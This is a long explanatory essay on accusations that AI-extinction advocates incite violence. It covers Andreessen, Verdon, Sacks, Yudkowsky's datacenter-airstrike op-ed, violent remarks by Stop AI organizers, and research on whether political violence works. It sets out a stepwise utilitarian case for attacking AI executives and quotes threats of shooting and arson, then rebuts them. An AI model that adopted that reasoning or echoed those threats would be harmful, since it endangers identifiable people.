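# Do AI "doomers" incite violence? The charge by accelerationists and industry figures, and the replies

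## Who accuses AI safety advocates of inciting violence, and what do they claim?

Since 2023, some technology investors and supporters of rapid AI development have accused people who warn of human extinction from AI of calling for or causing violence. The accusers mainly cite a March 2023 op-ed in TIME magazine by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the April 2026 firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

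### The two camps

AI safety advocates campaign or do research to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them most fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that if developers build such a system before they know how to control its aims, it could pursue those aims at humanity's expense, with no chance to correct the mistake. Many advocates state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and these estimates range from a few percent to near certainty. Advocates also disagree about remedies, with some wanting governments to halt work on the most capable systems and others doing technical research inside the companies that build them.

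Opponents of AI safety advocates call them "doomers" or "decels", short for deceleration. "Doomer" is mostly a hostile word, though it is no longer used only by the people who coined it as an insult. Fortune's editors called the suspect in the Altman case "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in the headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

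Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, arose in opposition to this camp. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, co-founded it under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos" and wrote its manifesto with another anonymous account holder. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good and whose wealthiest supporters fund much AI safety work. In Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a podcast interview of 29 December 2023, Verdon argued that living things survive by capturing energy and using it to grow, so physics favors civilizations that grow. He concluded that people should help this process along by producing more energy, building human-level AI and settling other planets.

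Fridman asked Verdon about proposals from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists to give independent auditors access, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, require precautions when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and impose liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon thought the budget share was arbitrary and expected auditing firms to emerge without a mandate. He agreed that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. Otherwise, he trusted customers to reject unreliable products more than he trusted rules that the largest companies help to write. He fears a different catastrophe, in which a few companies and a government control AI between them.

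Verdon also has a business interest. He runs Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI, and limits on AI development would presumably shrink its market. Marc Andreessen, whom Verdon counts among the prominent people who adopted the e/acc label, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

### Andreessen's 2023 essay

Andreessen made the accusation of violence on 6 June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. Much of the essay praises what AI could do for medicine, education and wages. The accusation comes in the part about extinction and depends on the surrounding steps of his argument.

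He begins with a distinction economists draw from American Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, while "bootleggers" made money from the ban. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely believe in extinction risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. He adds that anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. In his view, sincere reformers provide cover for profiteers even when the reformers are right. He then concedes that attacking motives is not enough and promises to judge the arguments on their merits.

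He argues briefly that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that because it is not alive, it has no goals and will not want to kill anyone. A reader commenting at The Free Press gave the standard reply that a system need not be alive to do great harm, because it could pursue the goals people give it without human sense or morality.

Andreessen next calls the belief in extinction unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are fair questions, since a prediction that no observation could count against deserves suspicion. But the most direct test of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one, so people who fear the result have good reason to argue from indirect evidence. His own forecast, that AI will probably be the best thing civilization has ever made,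 is no easier to test in advance.

He writes that some believers want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and a precautionary policy that "may require large amounts of physical violence and death". A few lines later he describes their position as "already calling for physical violence". He names nobody in the passage, but his links include Yudkowsky's op-ed.

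Andreessen first mentions "military" airstrikes, which are acts of states, but his last phrase is just "physical violence", and a reader who sees only that could easily picture private attacks. He also extends the charge from one writer, Yudkowsky, to a whole camp. Alan Jacobs, a writer who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI". Andreessen does not speak of incitement here. He uses that word later, about social media, when he lists "incitements to real world violence" among the few kinds of content that nearly every society forbids.

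In the essay, Andreessen uses the charge that the believers' position already calls for violence to help justify questioning their motives, which he says he "would normally not do". His other reasons are that the position is so unscientific and so extreme. Jacobs points out that Andreessen had already been questioning their motives for several pages. Andreessen offers three explanations. He says AI builders who warn about their own work are boasting of its importance, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer was doing when he confessed guilt over the atomic bomb. He also says that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that concern about AI risk has "developed into a cult".

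He means the last of these seriously. He lists the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and says cults have trouble avoiding "violence and death". He then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, adding AI in square brackets. Where the definition mentions "dramatic events" that alone can change the world, he adds AI bans, airstrikes on data centers and nuclear strikes. Part of the resemblance comes from his own insertions. By this point he has also shifted the accusation from what safety advocates have proposed to what groups like theirs tend to do.

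Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still wrote that to answer the question by shouting about a cult "is not to respond to the question at all". He was a little unfair in saying that Andreessen had no rational response, since Andreessen's claim that machines have no goals is an argument, if a thin one. Jacobs was right about the cult accusation, though. If group pressure explains why people in one social circle agree with each other, outsiders have a reason to give that agreement less weight, but they have learned nothing about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

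Questions of motive also apply to investors. The same Free Press reader pointed to Andreessen's "immense conflict of interest" as a backer of AI companies, and the blog Disconnect noted that his firm had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI. If an executive who gains from regulation is a bootlegger, an investor who gains from its absence is in much the same position. That is a reason to check Andreessen's claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them, just as a researcher's salary doesn't refute a warning. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast conversation about the essay.

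### What Verdon has said

Verdon mostly accuses safety advocates of spreading pessimism, reasoning badly and serving big business, not of inciting violence. In the December 2023 interview with Fridman, he called the doom mindset a "fundamentally destructive force" because it is "hyperstitious", his word for a belief that makes its own fulfilment more likely. He also spoke of a "decel mind virus complex". He said that people prone to anxiety imagine bad futures and mistake this for estimating how probable they are, and that talk of doom helps large AI companies obtain regulation that protects them from competitors. He also suspected foreign adversaries of amplifying ideologies that favor slowing down, an idea he called "more conspiratorial".

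Verdon came closer to the accusation of violence in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, published on 2 July 2026. Much of the interview again concerned anxiety. He joked that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder, and said that former "full doomers" write to tell him that his philosophy lifted them out of depression. He mentioned violence in passing, saying that if AI systems ever acquire an interest in their own survival, a subculture that wants to destroy machines and "bomb the data centers" will provoke the war between people and machines that it fears.

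Hsu then described the Butlerian Jihad, the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, after which anyone who builds such a machine faces death. He asked whether doomers want a world like that. "Practically, yeah," Verdon answered, adding that some of them "are calling for Butlerian Jihad". Verdon also linked enforcing a worldwide ban on rival AI systems to coercion and violence.

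This is less direct than what Andreessen wrote. Verdon named no one and cited no text, and his remark about bombing was part of a prediction about how machines might react. When Hsu said that most doomers mean well, Verdon agreed about "most". He did not bring up the attack on Altman's home, though the interview appeared less than three months after it. Long interviews probably show Verdon at his mildest, and his posts may be harsher. He told Hsu's colleague that "Beff Jezos" is a character he created to take the opposite extreme from the safety camp, and that nuance does not spread on X.

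### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked safety advocates on different grounds. He wrote on X that a well-funded campaign had made Americans distrust AI, and he called the network behind it the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with extinction risk and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors close to effective altruism. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

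The poll cannot show that, because the two countries differ in many ways besides the size of their AI safety charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, concerns that a campaign about extinction would be unlikely to produce. He added that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor by Weiss-Blatt's count, said it backs nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

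Sacks's charge was about money and propaganda, not violence. Five months later, after the attack on Altman's home, others combined it with the charge of inciting violence. The investor Garry Tan, whom Verdon describes as a friend and "a famous e/acc", blamed the attack on an ideology "backed by billions" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*.

### Four claims inside one accusation

People who say that doomers incite violence may be making any of four claims. Each could be true even if the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

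1. Safety advocates call for violence. This is what Andreessen wrote, and anyone can check it against their published words. The answer depends on what counts as violence. Lawful force is force that states use or threaten under known rules, so that people can predict and avoid it. Vigilante violence is the work of private people acting outside the law. Someone who asks for a treaty that armies would enforce is asking for lawful force.

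2. Their beliefs imply violence, whatever they say in public. If AI is about to kill everyone, the reasoning goes, then attacking a laboratory would be justified, and believers who deny this are either inconsistent or hiding their real view. Quotations cannot settle the matter, because it turns on whether the conclusion follows from the belief.

3. Their words cause violence. Tan calls the attack on Altman's home "the predictable endpoint of an ideology", and Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the movement for "a new wave of political violence". Some critics of political rhetoric speak of stochastic terrorism, a contested term for public speech that makes violence by some unknown listener more likely without ordering it. To support a claim of this sort, an accuser needs evidence about what moved a particular attacker, and about what he would have done had he never met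 the warnings.

4. They are responsible for the violence, morally or legally. Causation alone does not establish this, since an honest warning can prompt a crime that its author neither wanted nor foresaw. In US law, incitement is speech that the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and that is likely to produce it. Moral blame has no such fixed test. It may depend on whether the speaker had good grounds for the warning, could have foreseen how a listener would take it, and did anything to discourage violence.

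## Have AI safety advocates called for violence?

Most people who say that safety advocates call for violence have in mind one sentence from "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years. An open letter had just asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which he thought was far too little. He argued that making a superintelligence safe could take decades, and that everyone would die if its builders failed on the first try.

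### What the op-ed proposed

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If the United States went first, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Owners of large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train these models, would shut them down. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods became more efficient. They would also sign international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad and track every GPU sold.

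If intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Allied nuclear-armed countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

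The sentence that mentions a "rogue datacenter" begins with a country that has not joined the agreement, though some readers took the phrase to mean a site that terrorists or a reckless company ran in defiance of their own government. Whether the nuclear passage seems reasonable depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. One early reader, who put the chance below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane", while another replied that even 15% would make AI far more frightening than nuclear war.

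### "Bombing" and "nuking" data centers

Accusers usually shorten this to a few words. The table compares two common short versions with the op-ed and with an earlier spoken remark by Yudkowsky.

| Wording | Who would act | Against what | On what condition | With what weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The op-ed | Governments enforcing a ban | A "rogue datacenter", including one in a country outside the agreement | A ban exists and someone defies it | An airstrike, accepting some risk of nuclear war |
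| "Bombing data centers" | Unspecified | Data centers in general | None | Bombs |
| "Nuking data centers" | Unspecified | Data centers in general | None | Nuclear weapons |
| The spoken remark | The United States and China | A country that defies a worldwide ban | The two have signed a treaty | Nuclear weapons |

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) calls the "bombing" version a fabricated quotation. He is right that the words are not his, and nobody should put them in quotation marks. As a loose paraphrase they are less false than he suggests, since an airstrike on a data center is a bombing. But the short version leaves out who would do it and when. He meant an air force enforcing a ban that already held everywhere else, but a reader who knew only the short version could not rule out a man with a truck bomb attacking one site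 while all the others kept running. Andreessen's phrase "already calling for physical violence" leaves out the same details.

Yudkowsky also calls the "nuking" version fabricated. He writes that a conventional missile would be enough, and he counts the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons among the great triumphs of the postwar era. The op-ed supports him, because it accepts a risk that a nuclear power might retaliate but does not propose a nuclear attack.

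The nuclear version comes from an off-the-cuff remark Yudkowsky made before he wrote the op-ed. He was imagining a world that had survived, and wondered how humanity could have reached a ban that held even against North Korea, and how the United States and China could have signed a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons to enforce it. He later wrote that he had forgotten making the remark. He said he had been picturing an end result, not endorsing a policy, and had thought any such policy hopeless at the time. He wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example."

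Accusers who still attribute the nuclear proposal to him should mention that he withdrew it. In 2026, he should have acknowledged the remark instead of treating the nuclear version as pure invention.

### Yudkowsky's defense

In the 2026 essay Yudkowsky acknowledges that he was asking for force, and writes that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that his treaty "is not an invocation of force". In his defense, he distinguishes lawful force from vigilante violence. In a well-run state, he argues, force comes from a short list of known sources, so someone who pays his taxes knows that the police will not shoot him over them. Most people use the word violence for force they cannot see coming or avoid. He concedes that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of his harvest, but says the peasant can at least stay alive by obeying.

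His institute has drafted a treaty that would gather expensive chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. Anyone could avoid an attack by not building an illegal data center. He wants Altman to be subject to the same rule as everyone else and to fear no other violence, "nor fire in the night".

He named the airstrike partly to make clear that this treaty, unlike some, could not exist only on paper, and partly because he expected critics to say he had not thought about enforcement if he left it out. His main reason is that a threat prevents a war only if the other side understands it. If North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he thinks diplomats should say plainly that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts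 that North Korea would answer a strike with nuclear weapons, but he would not spare the data center for fear of it. He has withdrawn the nuclear remark but still accepts the nuclear risk in the op-ed.

As evidence, Yudkowsky writes that, on one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein similarly misread diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But plainer words might not have stopped Hitler, because his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had persuaded him that the British were bluffing. A magazine article also differs from a diplomatic warning, and in March 2023 there was no treaty and no government for the threat to deter. Yudkowsky's reasoning better explains why a future alliance should speak plainly than why he needed the word "airstrike" in TIME.

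### Is it still a call for violence?

A few days after the attack on Altman's home, the podcast host Liron Shapira invited anyone who thought people like him had called for violence to come and argue the point. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted. Their debate is the fullest exchange on the question, and Shapira published the transcript as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*

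Shapira, who puts his p(doom) at about 50%, reads the op-ed as a proposal for a treaty, with enforcement as a footnote. He argues that any serious law may require the state to use force against someone who defies it, and that people don't normally call proposing such a law a call for violence. When he first read the op-ed, he imagined that all the major AI powers would sign, nobody would dare to build a forbidden data center, and no one would drop a bomb.

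Alioto focused on the airstrike. People work in data centers, he said, and blowing one up is violence whoever does it. He thought Yudkowsky should have used such language with presidents in private, because some magazine readers would misunderstand it. He would not have objected if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement", though he would have taken the phrase to include possible military action. Earlier in the debate, Shapira had asked about a policy of shooting trespassers who come close to blowing up vital infrastructure, and Alioto had called that violent rhetoric too, though justified.

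By that definition, anyone who wants armed guards at a dam is using violent rhetoric. Shapira granted that the definition was coherent, but it makes the accusation hardly damning. Alioto himself said the op-ed was "not a call for vigilante justice" and that Yudkowsky bore no responsibility for other people's crimes.

Alioto had a stronger argument about countries that never sign. He imagined France staying out of the treaty and its allies bombing a data center in Paris. Shapira, who had been describing strikes on a "violator" of a treaty that the world's nations had voted for, partly conceded. He said that if only the United States and China agreed, and then bombed sites in France or Russia, that would be "an internationally lawless thing to do". The op-ed supports Alioto here, because Yudkowsky wrote of a country "outside the agreement". But Alioto went too far when he said that Yudkowsky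 wanted a country to decide on a strike unilaterally, because Yudkowsky did not say who would decide.

Defenders of the op-ed reply that even a country that refused to join the treaty against biological weapons could expect sanctions, and perhaps eventually military action, if it openly built them. They also note that such a strike need not start a war, citing Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But the UN Security Council condemned that attack. And Yudkowsky's model for an AI treaty is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the main treaty in that effort, and its members did not attack them when they built their bombs.

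Most of what Yudkowsky asks of lawful force is that people can foresee it and avoid it, and a clear warning would let a non-member do both. But a shopkeeper who pays off a gang can also foresee and avoid violence. People usually expect a law to have some authority over those it binds, and a treaty has little over a country that rejected it. An airstrike on a signatory that cheated would be reasonably close to law enforcement, while one on a country that never signed would be closer to war, though governments would still be waging it.

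Another objection is that lawful and rightful are different things. A reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because the king was breaking established norms, and that Parliament's official standing had little to do with it. The reader added that states often use force capriciously, and that we should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people will abstain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. That comes closer to approving of private violence than anything in the op-ed, but it is one comment beneath an essay that argues against such violence at length. The historical point is a good one, and it means that Yudkowsky cannot rule out private attacks merely by calling them unlawful. He also argues that they would not stop AI.

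Some safety advocates accept the word "violence". In *You can't trust violence*, one of them agrees that Yudkowsky "called on the state to use violence", and adds that it is hard to imagine a more legitimate use of it than a government saving everyone's life. This seems the fairest short description of the op-ed. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks people who equate a call for government to enforce rules with a threat of violence usually do so in bad faith. Shapira once thought so too, but he came to believe that many of them are sincere and just don't get past the word "airstrike". Alioto's performance in the debate suggests that Shapira is right about at least some of them.

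### Remarks by other advocates

Accusers have stronger evidence than the op-ed, most of it from less prominent people. One of them is John Sherman, a journalist who hosted *For Humanity*, a podcast about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him to turn the subject into a "kitchen-table conversation", according to its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. It fired him soon afterward, when remarks from his show drew public criticism.

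Accounts of what Sherman said differ. *dirk's quick takes*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports him as saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how great the danger was. Another user in the same discussion described him as saying that people should burn the labs down and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder. If the second account is right, Sherman was approving of arson by a mob rather than making a careless prediction, and that is much closer to the accusation than an airstrike under a treaty is.

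The second user called the remarks "perilously close" to incitement. dirk answered that they fell far short of the legal test, since Sherman had not called for violence. The second user replied that a disturbed listener might act on such words even if they were legal. dirk also thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign. Perhaps it had, and the remarks may well predate Sherman's hiring. But his job was to speak to the whole country for the Center, and it is hard to see how he could have done that while explaining away a comment about destroying laboratories.

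Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that has repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, has routinely used harsher language. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic whose funding research Sacks relied on, collected examples in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The group said its blockades were a way to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Its account even called Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, a "pro-extinction murderer".

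Zvi wants advocates to stop calling people murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the labs brought violence on themselves, even when they believe these things are true. He sees nothing wrong with saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that is a claim about cause and effect and blames no one in particular. This distinction is sensible, because calling a man a murderer invites listeners to think about what he deserves, even though it does not amount to asking someone to kill him.

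In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's two main organizers, posted that if people treated AI developers with "reasonable precaution" in proportion to the danger they create, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Of the public statements covered here, this comes closest to a call for violence. It was about shooting people and mentioned no court or treaty, while Yudkowsky wrote about governments and a building. Reichstadter phrased it as a conditional and did not tell anyone to act. Stop AI calls itself nonviolent and, like PauseAI, a separate group campaigning to halt AI development, says it does not allow "even joking about violence". Reichstadter nevertheless remained one of its public faces. He later spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, and in November 2025 Stop AI listed him as a speaker at a press conference before a trial over the blockades.

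The other main organizer, Sam Kirchner, did not appear in court that day. Stop AI said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. Callers told the San Francisco police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and OpenAI locked down the offices.

Stop AI acted much more firmly this time. It kept Kirchner away from the money, expelled him, told the police, warned the large AI companies and published a statement disavowing his actions. The advocate who wrote *You can't trust violence* also called AI companies to alert their security teams. Sherman, whose podcast had once featured Kirchner, publicly begged him not to do anything violent and took the episode down. In early December the police were still looking for him.

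## Does believing that AI could kill everyone imply that violence is justified?

Some accusers accept that most safety advocates have never called for private violence, but argue that believing AI could kill everyone commits people to it. Alexander Campbell makes a version of this argument in his essay *The "Rational" Conclusion*, as did Dossier after the attack on Altman's home. Dossier thought the movement's condemnations of the attack sounded sincere, but asked what moral framework allows people who foresee extinction to "only write strongly worded op-eds". It concluded that they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action".

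Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. If AI development continues, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. Identifiable people, such as the heads of AI companies, are causing this.
3. It is permissible to harm a few people in order to save everyone.
4. Violence against those people would reduce the danger.
5. Therefore violence against them is justified.

Many advocates would reject the first step, since some put the risk at only a few percent, but Dossier argues that a consistent utilitarian, who judges acts only by their total effect on everyone's welfare, doesn't need certainty. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a handful of lives looks small by comparison.

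The second step is true in a loose sense, because the heads of AI companies choose to build these systems. But people can contribute to an outcome without changing it, as each voter does in a landslide. The argument works only if the outcome would be different without those company heads.

One of the most disputed questions in ethics is whether it is permissible to harm a few people to save many. Dossier says that most safety advocates "openly embrace" utilitarianism, but it doesn't quote any of them doing so.

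The list also leaves out the alternatives to violence, which someone who judges acts by their results has to consider. An attack would have to reduce the danger by more than years of research, lobbying or peaceful protest would, and someone in prison for arson can do very little of those.

### Would an attack make extinction less likely?

Yudkowsky accepts the first step, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he denies that violence would reduce the danger.

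Part of Yudkowsky's reason is that the people involved are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down tomorrow, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would leave for other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips, because customers already want more than Nvidia can make. No single researcher holds the crucial secret either, and if one died in an accident, he writes, somebody else would find a different piece of the puzzle a few months later.

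He also argues that partly stopping AI research would achieve almost nothing. Closing one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere, so a ban has to hold in every country. Shutting down 5% of AI research would only postpone everyone's death a little. Attacks would also frighten the public and the politicians whose support a ban needs.

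Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however sure the parent is that the child will die. One reader objected that an attacker would not see it this way. The reader argued that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence on how AI develops, so an attacker may believe he is buying time. Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to scare executives out of the race.

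Yudkowsky's point about replaceable people doesn't fully answer these readers, since a delay could be useful if governments used it to agree on a ban. But a successor might be more reckless than the person he replaced. Frightened companies might become more secretive, and governments might treat critics of AI as a security threat. A person can't tell from his p(doom) which of these effects would be largest.

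Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with an effective treaty and 95% without one, and the chance of a treaty is 10%. The total risk is 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 95%, or 86.5%. Now suppose an attack alienates enough politicians to cut the chance of a treaty to 8%. The total risk rises to 0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 95%, or 88.2%. So an attacker who already thought extinction very likely has made it 1.7 percentage points more likely, which adds 136 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

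The increase is the 2-point drop in the chance of a treaty multiplied by the 85 points that a treaty would take off the risk. So the more someone thinks a treaty would lower the risk, the worse they should think it is to endanger one. To break even, the attack would also have to slow the companies enough to lower the risk without a treaty from 95% to about 93%.

The same arithmetic can favor violence. If an attack somehow raised the chance of a treaty to 12%, the total risk would fall to 84.8%, and anyone who accepted the rest of the argument would have to approve of the attack. The example shows only that a high p(doom) does not justify an attack by itself. The justification also depends on whether violence helps or harms a cause, which researchers have studied.

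### Does political violence work?

Yudkowsky writes that, according to statistics, nonviolent movements are more likely to achieve their goals, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known numbers come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns were about twice as likely to succeed as armed ones. Chenoweth and Stephan thought this was because more people, and more kinds of people, are willing to join a peaceful movement.

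That finding is less secure than its fame suggests. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reran the book's eight main statistical models and found no statistically significant advantage for nonviolence in three of them. Dworschak also suspected that the data left out some nonviolent failures, because peaceful movements that fizzle out may leave less of a record than failed armed revolts. To test this, he added simulated nonviolent failures to the fullest model that still showed a significant effect, which covered 134 campaigns. On average, adding just one made the effect insignificant.

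Nonviolence is supposed to work partly through the number of people who take part. When Dworschak stopped adjusting for that number, nonviolence's advantage held up better against missing cases, but he found that some factor missing from the model might still explain it. The results don't show that violence works better, and he says they suggest at most that the two methods do equally well.

*Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* describes a newer dataset of movements from 1789 to 2019. Countries tended to become more democratic after nonviolent movements, while violent ones had no discernible relationship with democracy. The paper leaves open whether nonviolence caused the difference.

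Experiments on public opinion give more direct evidence on whether attacks reduce support for a movement. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results from 4,598 people. In such experiments, researchers typically describe a real or invented movement to people outside it and ask whether they would support it. Nonviolent movements won more support than violent ones, but the difference was fairly small, at a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25).

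In the studies that had a control group or other baseline, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09), while violence barely changed it (−0.03). So violent movements failed to gain support, but they didn't clearly lose any. This is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that movements which turn to violence lose the public's sympathy. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true advantage of nonviolence may be smaller than 0.25.

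Dickens (2025) points out in *Do Protests Work?* that what people say in a laboratory may not match what they do outside it, so he looked for natural experiments instead. Most of those he found rely on the weather. Rain often cancels protests, so researchers can compare places where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a planned protest with places where it stayed dry. Omar Wasow used this method to study violent protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that they backfired. Dickens rates that study's quality as medium. He has donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

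Chenoweth's *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023) reviews research on otherwise peaceful movements with a violent fringe. Organized armed violence appeared to reduce these movements' chances of success, while unarmed violence by crowds had more ambiguous effects.

Some research suggests that radicals can help their movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, in which people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright, 2023) argues that repeated waves of riots can exhaust a government until it gives in.

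Dossier asked what advocates would do if peaceful methods failed. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner (2023), in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, found that outsiders were more willing to support a movement's violence if it had first tried nonviolence without success. But most of the effects disappeared when the researchers told people that the violence might happen near them.

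One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union fought their way to power, and that every government has an interest in telling malcontents that violence fails. Another replied that Yudkowsky's qualification about functioning police excludes those revolutions. The first reader also cited the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, because some of its members later got good university jobs. But those jobs don't show that the bombings helped the group's cause.

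The same reader complained of publication bias, saying that nobody wants to write a paper finding that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. The complaint is probably partly right, though Onursal and colleagues have written a paper that comes very close to that finding.

A bigger difficulty is that these studies examine mass campaigns and riots or describe movements, and none is about a lone man with a firebomb. Most of the campaigns also aimed to change a single government, while a worldwide ban on superintelligence needs many governments to agree.

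One reader who had reviewed the research on protests thought the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest than an uprising. This reader was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. So the research gives a would-be attacker no good reason to think he would help his cause, and some reason to think he would hurt it. If riots do wear governments down, they do it through numbers and repetition, which a lone attacker lacks.

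### Is the restraint only strategic?

Campbell replies that this kind of restraint is strategic rather than moral. If a believer's only objection to firebombing a house is that it wouldn't work, he would have no reason to hold back once he came to think it would.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is open to this objection. He mentions that people who fear extinction may be good people with morals, but he doesn't pursue the point, because some readers would find it unconvincing. He relies instead on the one answer he thinks will satisfy everyone, that violence would not work. This makes sense if he is trying to stop a potential attacker, who may already believe that an attack is morally right, but it is less reassuring to everyone else.

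Most people seem to reject violence more on moral than on practical grounds. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Respondents supported nonviolent movements much more than violent ones, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally better, and less because they expected it to succeed.

Some people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. He replied that he had not said so, and linked to his 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues there that evolution has made people bad judges of when to break moral rules. A man who seizes power may sincerely believe he is doing it for the good of his tribe, because his ancestors gained from believing the same thing. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He concludes that people who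 know they have this flaw need rules they keep even when breaking them seems right, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

This answers part of Campbell's objection. The rule is meant for exactly those people who are convinced that a murder would help, so their conviction can't be a reason to make an exception. It also isn't obvious that higher stakes should weaken the rule, since people don't judge any better when they think the world is ending.

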